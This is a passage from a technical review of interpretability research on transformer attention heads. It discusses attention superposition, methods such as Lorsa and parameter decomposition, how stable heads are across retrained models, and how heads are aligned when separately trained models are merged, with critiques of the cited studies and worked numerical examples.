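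Jermyn and colleagues also tried a dictionary that covers attention outputs in several layers, which are closer to what the heads do. This improved the balance between accuracy and number of features "somewhat". If heads in different layers share a function, matching all the heads in one layer as a group could still miss part of it.

### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

A multi-token transcoder borrows the original heads' attention patterns. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, instead trained a replacement layer that learns its own. They call the method Lorsa, short for Low-Rank Sparse Attention. (This is a different group from the one behind the linear-regression experiments.)

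The replacement has about 6,000 small heads for each 12-head layer of Pythia-160M. Each small head reads one direction from the residual stream and writes along one direction. Groups of 64 share a QK circuit, so the small heads in a layer have 96 different attention patterns. At each position, only the 64 small heads with the largest outputs contribute, and training pushes their sum as close as possible to the original layer's output. In one set of tests, about 11% of the variation in that output remained unexplained.

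Many of Lorsa's learned units have recognisable functions. One repeats last names from earlier in the text, another supplies the next number in a sequence, and others attend to the first token. In 24 automated comparisons with sparse autoencoders, Lorsa's units were easier to interpret in six, harder in three and about equally easy in 15.

To find which original heads a unit came from, He and colleagues expressed each original head's output as a combination of the directions that the active units write along. The coefficients give each head's share of each unit, and a unit's shares add up to about one. The researchers averaged these shares over more than a million tokens. They defined the number of heads a unit extends over as the smallest number of heads whose shares together exceed 90%.

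The paper gives two different figures for the result. The main text puts the proportion of units spread over several heads at about 25%. The appendix that defines the criterion puts it at about half:

| Original heads needed to exceed 90% | Approximate share of Lorsa units |
|---|---|
| One | 1/2 |
| Two | 1/4 |
| Three | 1/8 |
| More than three | 1/8 |

The 25% might refer to units that need at least three heads, but He and colleagues don't say so. Half of the units extend over several heads by their criterion.

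The criterion is also broad. A unit with shares of 0.88 and 0.04 from its two main heads counts as extending over two, just like a unit with an even split. And because the units' directions are not perpendicular, a share can depend on which other units the method has learned. Suppose two units write along $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (-0.6,\ 0.8)$. Original head A writes $(0.4,\ 0)$ and original head B writes $(0,\ 0.8)$. Then

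$$\text{A} = 0.4\,w_1, \qquad \text{B} = 0.6\,w_1 + w_2 .$$

The first unit gets 40% of its strength from A and 60% from B, so it is spread over two heads. But B writes nothing in the first unit's direction. Two units along the horizontal and vertical axes would describe the same outputs, with one unit per head. On this token alone, the training objective doesn't favour either description. Other tokens may favour one of them, so the sharing in Lorsa isn't necessarily an artefact, but we can't rule out an artefact from the shares alone.

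### An induction unit in two heads

The main example from He and colleagues is a unit that performs induction only for "you". If "you" followed the current token earlier in the text, as in "thank you", the unit attends to that "you" and promotes "you" as the next token. Heads 5.0 and 5.7 contribute almost equally to the unit's strength.

Heads 5.0 and 5.7 are both induction heads, but 5.0 seems to matter more for induction in general. He and colleagues measured how much each head contributes directly to the model's induction predictions, without passing through later attention heads. Head 5.0 scored 4.00, by far the highest in the model, and 5.7 scored 0.62. Perhaps 5.7 specialises in certain words, including "you", in which case the heads partly divide the cases. The shares and the scores also measure different things, namely what the heads write and how that changes the prediction. In either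 case, these look like two overlapping induction heads that a researcher can understand separately.

Whether this counts as superposition depends on what one calls a unit. If induction for "you" and induction for last names are separate units, the two heads share far more units than there are heads, but if all induction is one unit, they share only that one and nothing is in superposition. Lorsa tends towards the first count because each of its units can write along only one direction, so it splits copying into many units, as sparse autoencoders do.

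The data may not determine how large a unit should be. Jermyn and colleagues grouped their transcoder's units by the heads each unit used, thinking they might find many small groups for skip trigrams and a few large ones for copying. Instead, group sizes varied smoothly from small to large.

He and colleagues ran another test that bears on how much units gain from using several heads. They fixed the replacement layer's QK circuits to those of the original heads, so that each unit had to use one original head's attention pattern, much as in the single-head transcoders. The unexplained variation rose from 11.3% to 12.4%. He and colleagues compared errors at a fixed number of active units, while Jermyn and colleagues compared the number of active units at equal error. A small reduction in error can require many more units, so this small rise could be consistent with Jermyn and colleagues' factor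 of two to four.

He and colleagues also give two weaker arguments for attention superposition. First, they cite heads with several roles, but a head can have several roles without superposition. Second, they say the survey of GPT-2 small failed to interpret over 90% of heads, but the survey's estimate was that about 90% of heads do at least two tasks.

Splitting a layer into finer units doesn't remove joint computation either. For the prompt "36 + 62 =" in Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found three Lorsa units that together identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. A second model could identify 36 with units that respond to different sets of numbers, and those units would have no one-to-one counterparts in the first model.

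### Splitting the weights of a small language model

The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits a model's weights instead of reproducing its activations with a new layer. The researchers applied it to a language model with four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\, v_c^{\top},$$

where each piece reads one direction $v_c$ and writes one direction $u_c$. A second network learns to predict which pieces the model needs at each position. To test the prediction, training weakens or removes the other pieces, both at random and in the combinations that do the most damage, and penalises any change in the model's output. Other penalties favour needing as few pieces as possible and using each piece rarely.

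The method found about 10,000 pieces in use across the model's 24 matrices, of which an average of 205 are needed at each position. The description is far from complete. With only the needed pieces, the model predicted about as well as the original model did when 8% to 12% of its training compute had been used. A long enough search could also find combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal drastically changed the output.

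In a query or key matrix, the weights of all six heads sit side by side. The vector $u_c$ therefore has six parts, one for each head. For a query piece $c$ and a key piece $c'$, the contribution to head $h$'s attention score between positions $t$ and $s$ is

$$(x_t \cdot v_c)\,\left(u_c^{h} \cdot R_{t-s}\, u_{c'}^{h}\right)(x_s \cdot v_{c'}),$$

leaving out a constant scale. Here $x_t$ and $x_s$ are the normalised residual stream vectors, and $R_{t-s}$ is the rotation that represents the distance between the positions. The first and last factors are the same for every head, and only the middle one differs. A pair of pieces therefore represents one condition on the two tokens, and each head responds to that condition with its own strength and its own preference for near or distant tokens.

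By default, every piece can have weights in all six heads, so finding one in several heads is only weak evidence of joint computation. The penalties can also encourage sharing. If two heads read the same direction $v$ and the model needs both at the same positions, two separate pieces count twice, while their sum, $(u^1 + u^2)\,v^{\top}$, is a single piece and counts once. The method can therefore join the two even if later layers use the heads' outputs for unrelated purposes.

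However, the penalties still allow a piece to be concentrated in a few heads. One query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". Together with two key pieces, it makes the model attend from these verbs back to earlier words such as "it" and "there", as in "it is" or "there seems". Its weights are mostly in head 3 of layer 1, with a smaller part in head 5 and almost nothing elsewhere. The wide spread of other pieces is therefore stronger evidence about the model than it would be if the method spread every piece widely.

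### Looking back to recent tokens

The best evidence for a function shared between heads comes from attention to recent tokens in layer 1. L1H1 is the model's clearest previous-token head and gives the previous token about 60% of its attention, but other heads in the layer also attend to that token. One query piece, number 316, and one key piece, number 329, seem to produce this attention in all of them. The query piece is necessary at 96.7% of positions and the key piece at 99.8%. Their combined effect on attention is greatest at short distances, both in L1H1 and in other heads.

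The researchers then removed query pieces one at a time. Removing piece 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect on average attention by distance. This is good evidence that piece 316 helps produce the attention to recent tokens in several heads.

It is weaker evidence that the heads work together, because removing piece 316 removes its part in all six heads at once. Attention would fall in all of them even if each head used its part independently. If the two pieces also respond with roughly constant strength, the first and last factors in the formula hardly vary, and the pair only gives each head a fixed preference for certain distances. Several heads could each have such a preference independently.

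The researchers compared the directions that the heads' OV circuits read and write to see whether the heads carry the same information. They gave more weight to directions along which the data varies. The subspaces the heads read from overlap about as much as random ones or slightly less, and those they write to overlap about as much as random ones or slightly more. The researchers take this as weak evidence that the heads carry mostly different information from the same recent tokens.

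The heads would then do more than duplicate one another. Each reads at most 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, so one head can't pass on everything about the previous token. Five heads could pass on up to 640 dimensions if their reading directions did not overlap. How they divide the content could differ between refits, especially where their attention patterns are similar enough for content to move between heads with little effect on performance. Each model could then have several previous-token heads, but one-to-one matching might find no two across the models that carry the same information.

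### A second behaviour in the same head

L1H1 also takes part in attention to punctuation, line breaks and other boundaries in the text. The same query piece, 316, combines here with key piece 119, which the model needs at about 16% of positions. The pair affects almost every head in the layer, but at different distances:

| Head in layer 1 | Attention associated with pieces 316 and 119 |
|---|---|
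| L1H0 and L1H5 | Boundaries a few tokens back |
| L1H1 | More attention from a boundary token to itself |
| L1H2 | Slight attention to very recent boundaries |
| L1H3 | Less clear, apparently a smaller set of boundary tokens, usually nearby |
| L1H4 | Boundaries many tokens back |

This looks like a function with divided cases, because the heads cover different distances. The researchers suggest that it could help the model close brackets, continue lists or recognise that a token is inside a quotation. The evidence, which comes from the weights and from attention patterns calculated using only this pair of pieces, is less direct than for recent tokens. They say they can't know why the model moves the information without tracing how later layers use it.

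These two behaviours make L1H1 hard to match as a whole. It shares one query piece with the other heads, and the effect of that piece depends on which key piece it is paired with. Another model might have a head that closely matches L1H1's attention to the previous token, while other heads attend to boundaries.

### The missing example of attention superposition

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspect some units of attention extend over several heads but have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". Adam Jermyn is an author of both this statement and the earlier report, which claimed significant evidence of attention superposition. The two positions are compatible because a better fit over 100,000 units can suggest that sharing is common without confirming any individual case.

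Luger and colleagues would like to see an example of a behaviour that is hard to interpret from any one head but becomes clear from looking at a few heads together as they attend between tokens, though they don't set this out as a formal standard. They exclude the heads that help Claude Haiku 3.5 decide where to break a line because each is interpretable on its own, even though together they do something complex.

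They would also welcome a subtler example, modelled on a feature for Hebrew text that earlier work found in an MLP layer. Each attention head would have an understandable main function, but many of the heads would also respond weakly to something else, which could be detected only from their combined responses. A toy model should then reproduce the example, because it isn't clear that existing toy models, including Anthropic's own, capture anything that happens in real heads.

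The older findings don't meet this description, because name movers, long-prefix induction heads, and the subject and relation heads in factual recall all have jobs we can identify separately. Lorsa's unit for "you" doesn't meet it either, because heads 5.0 and 5.7 are both recognisable induction heads.

In its work on parameter decomposition, Goodfire presents attention to recent tokens and to boundaries as cases where pairs of pieces, spread across heads, seem to perform a specific role. The work came out too late for the statement to discuss it as a published result. The paper is dated April 2026, but Goodfire's *Paper Summary* dates its release to 5 May 2026, the day after Luger and colleagues published theirs. Some of Anthropic's researchers knew of the work, since the acknowledgements thank three of the HeadVis study's authors for technical discussions.

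That description is reasonable, but neither case is the missing example, because L1H1 is easy to recognise as a previous-token head and the other heads' attention to recent tokens is visible in their average patterns. The researchers reserve the term "attention superposition" for layers that distribute their computations across a smaller number of heads, and they don't claim to have shown this. Layer 1 uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces but has only six heads. These counts don't show whether the layer has superposition, because several pieces can belong to one computation and a head with 128 dimensions can hold several pieces without it.

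Attention to boundaries is the better candidate for a function spread over several heads. Some heads attend to boundaries weakly compared with their other behaviour, so a researcher who looked only at their strongest attention might miss it. But L1H4's attention to boundaries is visible in its ordinary attention pattern, and the researchers haven't shown that later layers depend on the combined contribution of several heads.

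A more direct test would remove or keep a piece's weights in one head at a time and measure the behaviour that depends on them. The three ways of sharing a function predict different results:

| How the heads share the function | Remove one head's part | Keep only one head's part |
|---|---|---|
| As copies | Little changes | The function mostly survives |
| By dividing cases or content | That head's cases or content suffer | Only those cases or that content survive |
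| Only jointly | Most cases suffer | Almost nothing survives |

Such a test has to check whether later heads compensate for the loss, as the backup name movers do. A result in the last row would establish that heads compute a unit jointly, but superposition would also require that the same heads carry other units in the same way and that these units outnumber the heads. Luger and colleagues suggest first trying existing decomposition methods on a few early-layer heads that researchers already understand. The line-width head would be a useful case because the methods should separate its three behaviours into three units, though each unit might still extend into other heads.

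## Comparing and merging separately trained models

Some researchers test whether the heads of separately trained models correspond by measuring how similar the heads are, or how much removing them harms the model. Others average the weights of paired heads and check whether the combined model still works.

### When head numbers carry over

If two models descend from the same trained model, heads with the same layer and head number usually still correspond. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) found that matching heads this way was effective even between models fine-tuned on different datasets. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, followed a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters as its training moved from one collection of web text to another. The same five heads passed a test for induction at the end of both phases.

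Attention heads have no shared numbering across models trained from different random starts. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports that the same search for copying heads found differently numbered heads in GPT-2 small and DistilGPT2. The paper presents this as evidence that the search works in both models, not that any head in one has the same role as a head in the other.

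Its results also show how easily a comparison based on ablation can go wrong. The correct method removes a head's output before the layer's output matrix combines the heads. A naive method removes a slice of the combined output, where every coordinate contains contributions from all the heads. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057.

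### How similar heads are after retraining

Bali and colleagues made the largest comparison of refits, with 26 architectures. Twenty-four cover every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLP layers, and Adam or AdamW as the optimiser. The other two are GPT-2 small (12 layers of 12 heads) trained with each optimiser. The researchers trained 50 refits of each small architecture and 5 of each version of GPT-2 small, for a total of 1,210 models.

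They ran 100 prompts through each model and recorded every head's attention pattern. For head $i$ in one refit, the anchor $m$, the stability score is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\ \max_j\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \cos\!\left(A_i^m(p),\, A_j^n(p)\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of refits, $P$ is the set of prompts, and $j$ runs over the heads in the same layer of refit $n$. The cosine treats each attention pattern as a single vector. A score of 1 means each of the other refits has a head in that layer with the same patterns, up to a constant factor.

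In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer and MLPs, trained with Adam, the average score was 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models, and in the 8- and 12-layer models the least stable layer was near the middle. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly. For most heads, the best match was still in the same layer, although for heads in middle layers it was more often in a neighbouring one.

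Best-match scoring lets heads share a partner, so its average is at least as high as that of any one-to-one matching within a layer. Suppose two heads have similarities of 0.95 and 0.90 with the first head of another model, and 0.40 and 0.35 with the second. Best-match scoring gives an average of 0.925, while either one-to-one pairing gives 0.65. The score of 0.70 in layer 5 is therefore evidence against a close one-to-one matching of attention patterns there, but the score of 1.0 in layer 1 is not evidence for a unique one-to-one matching.

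Bali and colleagues also compared heads within the same model and found that those in early and late layers resembled one another, while those in middle layers were more distinct. If all the heads in a layer attend alike, each will closely match a head in another refit, whether or not the two have anything else in common. Some of the stability of early and late layers may come from this redundancy among their heads.

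### Other influences on the stability score

Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Bali and colleagues attribute this to more variable interactions between tokens, but the measure itself can produce such a drop. Compare a previous-token head with a head that spreads its attention evenly over the current and earlier tokens. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the cosine similarity of their patterns is

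$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n}{n}},$$

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. The two heads follow the same rules throughout. They look similar on short prompts because early tokens have few places to attend to, and the first token can attend only to itself.

Layers with larger query weights, which can sharpen attention, also tended to be less stable. Across layers, the correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 architectures with more than two layers, but ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. The researchers therefore tried AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLP layers and in all the attention-only models, with almost no change in how well they predicted text.

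One explanation is that shrinking the weights settles choices the training data leaves open, so refits divide the work among heads more similarly. But smaller query weights also tend to make attention more diffuse, which can raise the score by itself. Suppose two heads attend to the same ten tokens, but each gives the most weight to a different one. If each gives its top token a weight of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01, the cosine similarity is 0.02. If each gives its top token 0.19 and each of the others 0.09, the similarity is 0.91, although the top tokens still differ. Checking whether ablating matched heads has more similar effects in AdamW refits would help separate the two explanations.

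The score also leaves out the OV circuit, so it can overrate the similarity of heads that copy different information. Two heads that follow the same rule can also score low if earlier heads store the relevant information at different tokens, as could happen with the place-name head in Claude Haiku 3.5.

### Whether refits redistribute the same functions

The refits predict text about equally well despite their unstable heads, and Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads that write to it. The refits may perform the same functions but distribute them differently among heads. The earlier examples show that this can happen, but the comparison with the residual stream doesn't establish that it happened in these refits.

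The researchers compared residual streams with a different measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures how similar each model's internal vectors for different inputs are to one another, then compares those similarities between models. If two models both represent inputs 1 and 2 alike and input 3 differently, they score highly even if their vectors point in unrelated directions. This suits residual streams, which have no shared coordinates between models, but a CKA of 0.9 can't be compared directly with an attention similarity of 0.7 because the two measures use different scales.

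The residual stream can be highly stable across refits even when the heads do different things, because it also contains much that the heads in a given layer did not write, including the token embeddings. Suppose that, in the simplest version of CKA, this common content contributes three times as much to the table of similarities as the heads do. If the heads' contributions in two refits have nothing in common, the score is still $9/(9+1) = 0.9$.

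A fairer test would apply CKA to each head's output and to the layer's summed attention output, before the layer adds it to the residual stream. If separate training runs distribute the same functions differently across heads, the summed outputs should be more similar than the best-matched individual heads.

The unstable heads may still contribute to the model's predictions. Bali and colleagues ablated heads one at a time and found that, in later layers, less stable heads tended to matter more for prediction, although the correlations within layers were small and noisy.

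### Retrieval heads in three models

Researchers can test whether heads selected in the same way are equally important, instead of comparing attention patterns. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues studied retrieval heads, which find facts in long texts, in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They built eight tasks that require extracting a fact from the annual reports American companies file with regulators. For each task and model, they ranked the retrieval heads, removed the highest-ranking ones and measured accuracy on all eight tasks.

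Within a model, removing the heads selected for one task generally hurt performance on the other tasks too. After allowing for the number of heads removed, how disruptive it was to remove a given task's heads in one model explained only 2% to 15% of the variation in another. The models were more alike in which tasks suffered, with 18% to 59% of the variation explained.

Anand and colleagues conclude that the models extract facts with different sets of heads but have similar weaknesses. Their patching experiments support the claim that the selected heads carry the answer. Restoring these heads' original outputs recovered a substantial share or nearly all of the lost log-probability, while restoring random heads, low-ranked heads or other heads from the same layers did not.

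The weak agreement between groups is harder to interpret. If all eight groups in a model do similar damage, the differences between them may be mostly noise, which does not correlate across models even when the heads correspond well. The models could also agree on tasks because some tasks are harder. A model that barely manages a task will fail it after many kinds of damage, so two models can have the same weak tasks without performing them in the same way. None of these figures is precise, because they come from only eight tasks and three pairs of models.

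The study compares the effects of groups of heads and does not try to match individual heads across models. It gives evidence that a ranking of important head groups does not transfer from one model to another, but an individual retrieval head could still have a close match in the other model.

### One task solved in different layers

Xu trained six refits of a model with 51 million parameters on simple stories. Some texts also mentioned a secret code and later asked for it, so the model had to retrieve one of 512 codewords. To find the heads involved, Xu measured how many directions each head's output used at the point where the model had to answer. This number, the participation ratio, is

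$$\text{PR} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the output's squared size that lies along its $i$-th principal direction. A head that always writes along the same direction has a ratio of 1. A head that retrieves different codewords writes in many directions and has a higher ratio. Xu selected the heads whose ratio changed most during training:

| Refit | Selected heads (layers numbered 0 to 7) |
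|---|---|
| s42 | Layer 0: heads 3, 6, 14, 15 |
| s271 | Layer 6: 1, 10; layer 7: 9, 15 |
| s149 | Layer 6: 2, 5, 6, 7; layer 7: 13 |
| s256 | Layer 5: 10; layer 6: 2, 4; layer 7: 6, 13 |
| s123 | Layer 5: 5; layer 6: 5, 11; layer 7: 2, 4, 13 |
| s314 | Layer 5: 7, 14, 15; layer 7: 0, 5 |

Some head numbers recur, such as head 13 in layer 7, which appears in three refits. Xu describes these refits as sharing heads, but head numbers are arbitrary labels, so we should compare the overlap with chance, as *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) does for related versions of one model. If one refit has $a$ selected heads in a layer of 16 and another has $b$, random numbering gives an expected overlap of $ab/16$. Summed over all layers and all pairs of the last five refits, the expected total is about 5.1 shared heads, and the actual total is 5.

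The difference in layers is more informative, at least for the two refits that Xu compared by ablation. Removing the four selected heads from s42 lowered retrieval accuracy from 0.84 to 0.15, while removing all 32 heads in layers 6 and 7 lowered it only to 0.83. In s271, removing four selected heads from those two layers lowered accuracy from 0.53 to 0.27, while removing random heads from the same layers hardly changed it. A method that compares only heads in the same layer of each model, as Bali and colleagues' main score does, would miss this difference.

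Xu also removed heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 of layer 0 from s271, and accuracy fell to 0.25. Xu concludes from this that both refits use these four heads. But the control for s271 removed random heads from layers 6 and 7, so removing any four heads from layer 0 might have lowered accuracy as much. The experiment shows that s271 depends on something in layer 0, but not that head 14 in one refit corresponds to head 14 in the other.

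The four heads in s42 also partly compensate for one another's removal. Removing them one at a time lowered accuracy by 0.01, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.25, or 0.37 in total, but removing them together lowered it by 0.69. A comparison that relied on single-head ablations would underestimate the importance of at least some of these heads.

On texts with longer gaps and misleading tokens, refit s271 reached an accuracy of 0.66 and refit s42 reached 0.33, so the two do not simply divide one function differently. If two models behave differently on such texts, some of their heads may have no exact counterpart, even when matched as a group.

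### Averaging weights as a test of matching

To merge two models, researchers first rearrange the parts of model B to line up with those of model A, without changing what B computes, and then average the weights. If two paired heads do the same job, their average should still do it, but averaging a previous-token head with an induction head will probably produce a head that does neither job well.

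The usual measure of success is the loss barrier, which is how far the loss of a mixture rises above the corresponding mixture of the two models' own losses:

$$B = \max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1}\left[L(\lambda\theta_A + (1-\lambda)\theta_B) - \lambda L(\theta_A) - (1-\lambda) L(\theta_B)\right].$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights after alignment, and $L$ is the loss. A barrier of zero means that no mixture of the two models has a higher loss than the correspondingly weighted average of their losses.

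Merging can fail even when the heads are paired correctly. Suppose a head in model B has the same query and key weights as its partner in model A, but multiplied by −1. The minus signs cancel in the QK circuit, so the two heads attend identically, but their query and key weights average to zero. Researchers must therefore also align the dimensions inside each head, the MLP neurons, and the residual stream.

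### Head permutation in BERT

Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, took five separately trained copies of BERT, an older language model that predicts missing words, and merged all ten pairs. They ran about 100,000 sentences through both models in each pair and correlated each dimension of each head's output in one model with each dimension in the other. For every pair of heads, one from each model, they found the reordering of dimensions that best matched the two heads. They then chose the one-to-one pairing of heads with the highest total correlation.

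With the MLP neurons aligned in every case, the barriers were:

| Treatment of the attention heads | Loss barrier | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Average without alignment | 4.31 | 0.21 |
| Pair heads by number, reorder dimensions inside them | 4.13 | 0.20 |
| Reorder dimensions freely across heads | 3.97 | 0.25 |
| Pair heads one-to-one, reorder dimensions inside them | 3.71 | 0.23 |

One-to-one pairing did best, but its advantage over pairing by number is only 0.42, modest relative to the standard errors. A barrier of 3.71 is also very high. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the merged model's perplexity is about 41 times that of its parents.

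This poor result is weak evidence about whether the heads correspond. Verma and Elbayad left the residual stream unaligned because every reordering they tried made the merged models worse at predicting missing words. Even perfectly matched heads would then read and write in different coordinates. Inside the heads, they allowed only reorderings, which cannot undo a rotation or a change of sign. This limit could also help explain why the average correlation between matched features never exceeded 0.3.

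### Soft alignment with optimal transport

Imfeld, Graldi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Fusion with Optimal Transport*, doubted that heads must align one-to-one. They combined the weights of all the heads in a layer and aligned individual dimensions, so one dimension in model A could correspond to a weighted mixture of dimensions from several heads in model B. They also tried a hard alignment, in which each dimension had exactly one partner.

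They tested the method mainly on vision transformers, which classify images by treating small patches as tokens. On CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, two parent models had accuracies of about 92%. The merged models did as follows without further training:

| Method | Accuracy with two parents | Accuracy with five parents |
|---|---|---|
| Average without alignment | 7.6% | 9.5% |
| Hard alignment | 24.5% | 43.3% |
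| Soft alignment | 60.9% | 46.6% |

Soft alignment looks much better than hard alignment with two parents, but this doesn't show that one head in A corresponds to several in B. The hard alignment paired single dimensions, so it risked the head contamination described earlier and did not test a one-to-one matching of whole heads.

Imfeld and colleagues also merged two trained models using a completely soft alignment, in which every dimension in A corresponds equally to every dimension in B. This alignment contains no information about which heads match, yet the merged model reached 47% accuracy, well above the result for hard alignment. Merging a trained model with an untrained one gave 10%, which is chance level. Imfeld and colleagues infer that even the completely soft alignment transfers knowledge, but whatever it transfers cannot depend on pairing the right heads.

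The results were also much weaker on harder image tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, merging parents with about 65% accuracy produced models with at most 13%. For BERT, the completely soft alignment worked best, so there too the method gained nothing from finding which parts correspond. Further training brought the merged models slightly above their parents on CIFAR-100, but a model made by averaging two parents without any alignment also recovered to their level, so performance after retraining is a poor test of matching.

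### One-to-one pairing with a rotated residual stream

The best results come from Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. They paired whole heads one-to-one by the similarity of their QK and OV circuits, reordered the MLP neurons, and rotated model B's residual stream to align with model A's. They call this weight matching because it needs no data. In learned matching, they then adjusted the pairings and the rotation to reduce the averaged model's loss while keeping B's function unchanged.

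They applied both methods to small vision transformers and to a pair of small GPT-2-style language models, all with 6 layers of 8 heads:

| Method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average without alignment | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

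Rotating the residual stream helped most. The head pairings found by weight matching stayed essentially the same during learned matching, while the rotation changed slightly. This suggests that earlier attempts failed largely because the models used different coordinates, rather than because their heads had no partners. For the language models, a barrier of 0.41 still corresponds to a perplexity about 1.5 times that of the parents.

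Theus and colleagues also tried soft pairings of heads and neurons in vision transformers. These often improved the model made by averaging the two parents, but the aligned version of B no longer computed exactly the same function as B. A strict pairing is a special case of a soft one, so some of the improvement could come just from the extra freedom to fit the averaged model.

### What successful merging implies

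The zero barriers are good evidence against the strongest form of the distributed view, in which refits usually divide their work so differently that no one-to-one pairing is useful. Merging can expose such differences when they involve attention patterns. For example, the section on small models describes two models that each track one process with a decay rate of 0.7 and another with a rate of 0.3. In model 1, each head serves one process. In model 2, evidence about the second process is twice head Q's contribution minus head P's.

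Pair P with model 1's first head and Q with its second, and suppose that merging averages both the attention patterns and the strengths with which the heads write. At distance 1, the merged second head has an attention weight of 0.4 and writes with strength 1.5, while the first has a weight of 0.7 and a strength of −0.5. Together they give the evidence a weight of

$$1.5 \times 0.4 - 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.25$$

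instead of 0.3. At distance 2 the weight is 0.04 instead of 0.09, and at distance 3 it is −0.01 instead of 0.03, so evidence in favour of a state becomes slight evidence against it. Both parents are right, but their average is wrong.

Merging may not expose a different division of content between heads with the same attention pattern. In the earlier example with four kinds of information, one model's heads had the OV matrices $E_1+E_2$ and $E_3+E_4$, and the other's had $E_1+E_3$ and $E_2+E_4$. Averaging the OV matrices nevertheless gives

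$$\left(E_1 + \tfrac12 E_2 + \tfrac12 E_3\right) + \left(\tfrac12 E_2 + \tfrac12 E_3 + E_4\right) = E_1 + E_2 + E_3 + E_4,$$

which is exactly what both models compute. The opposite pairing would work too. A zero barrier therefore doesn't establish that paired heads carry the same content.

This depends on averaging the OV matrices themselves. The first merged matrix has rank 3, which is too high for a head of dimension 2. Averaging the value and output weights separately keeps each merged head at its normal size but gives a worse result. Even with the best possible alignment, half of $E_2$ and half of $E_3$ end up in the wrong place. Theus and colleagues use the two circuits as the standard description of each head. If they also averaged the circuits directly, their merged heads could have up to twice the usual rank, which would make merging easier.

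Learned matching has another advantage because it chooses the rotation using the averaged model's loss. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters, far fewer than the model has weights but enough to favour an alignment that happens to average well. Some paired heads may also differ without affecting the result, particularly in models trained on simple image tasks.

A direct control would keep the learned rotation and the MLP pairing but shuffle the heads. The pairing of heads would not matter if the barrier stayed at zero, but a sharp rise would mean that heads have specific partners, or at least specific groups of partners. Theus and colleagues tried learned matching without the initial alignment, and barriers remained after 15 rounds of training, but this removed the starting alignment of the neurons and residual stream as well as the heads.

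Their results also don't contradict the instability that Bali and colleagues found, because Theus and colleagues used shallower models and weight decay, both of which probably raise stability. Bali and colleagues have published their trained models, so researchers could measure stability in the same refits they merge. Averaging the attention heads in only one layer at a time would show whether the barrier is highest in the middle layers. If those layers merged well despite stability scores near 0.70, much of the difference between the refits' attention patterns there would not matter for prediction.

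## Matching groups of heads or subspaces instead of whole heads

When the same functions are divided among heads differently in two models, comparing whole heads understates how much the models have in common. The alternative is to compare larger units, such as groups of heads, or smaller ones, such as the directions a head writes along. Both make false matches easier to find, so they need stricter controls.

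A small example shows what each method can detect. Let $f$ and $g$ be two functions of an attention layer. For each function, record everything it writes on a set of test texts and string the numbers together into one long vector. Suppose that the two vectors are perpendicular and have length one. Model A has one head for $f$ and one for $g$. In model B, the two heads write

$$B_1 = 0.6f + 0.4g, \qquad B_2 = 0.4f + 0.6g.$$

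Both layers add $f+g$ to the residual stream, so later layers receive the same contribution from either. For now, suppose also that the two models use the same coordinates.

### Assignment and transport

One-to-one matching starts from a table of costs. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between head $i$ of model A and head $j$ of model B, the cost of pairing them is $c_{ij} = 1 - s_{ij}$. Linear assignment finds the pairing $\pi$ with the lowest total cost,

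$$\min_{\pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{H} c_{i,\pi(i)},$$

where $\pi$ gives each of the $H$ heads a different partner. Twelve heads allow 479,001,600 pairings, but standard algorithms find the best one without trying them all.

In the example, the cosine similarity between $f$ and $B_1$ is $0.6/\sqrt{0.6^2+0.4^2} = 0.83$, and between $f$ and $B_2$ it is 0.55. The best pairing therefore matches $f$ with $B_1$ and $g$ with $B_2$. It scores 0.83 even though the two layers do exactly the same thing.

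A real difference between the models could produce the same score. Suppose B's heads instead wrote $0.6f + 0.4h$ and $0.6g + 0.4k$, where $h$ and $k$ are functions that model A lacks. The best pairing would again score 0.83. Only the similarity between the two models' summed outputs distinguishes the cases, because it is 1 in the original example and 0.83 here.

For many-to-many matching, the table of weights $P_{ij}$ is usually a transport plan, whose rows and columns have fixed sums. The best plan has the lowest total cost:

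$$\min_{P \ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, c_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{H_A}, \qquad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{H_B}.$$

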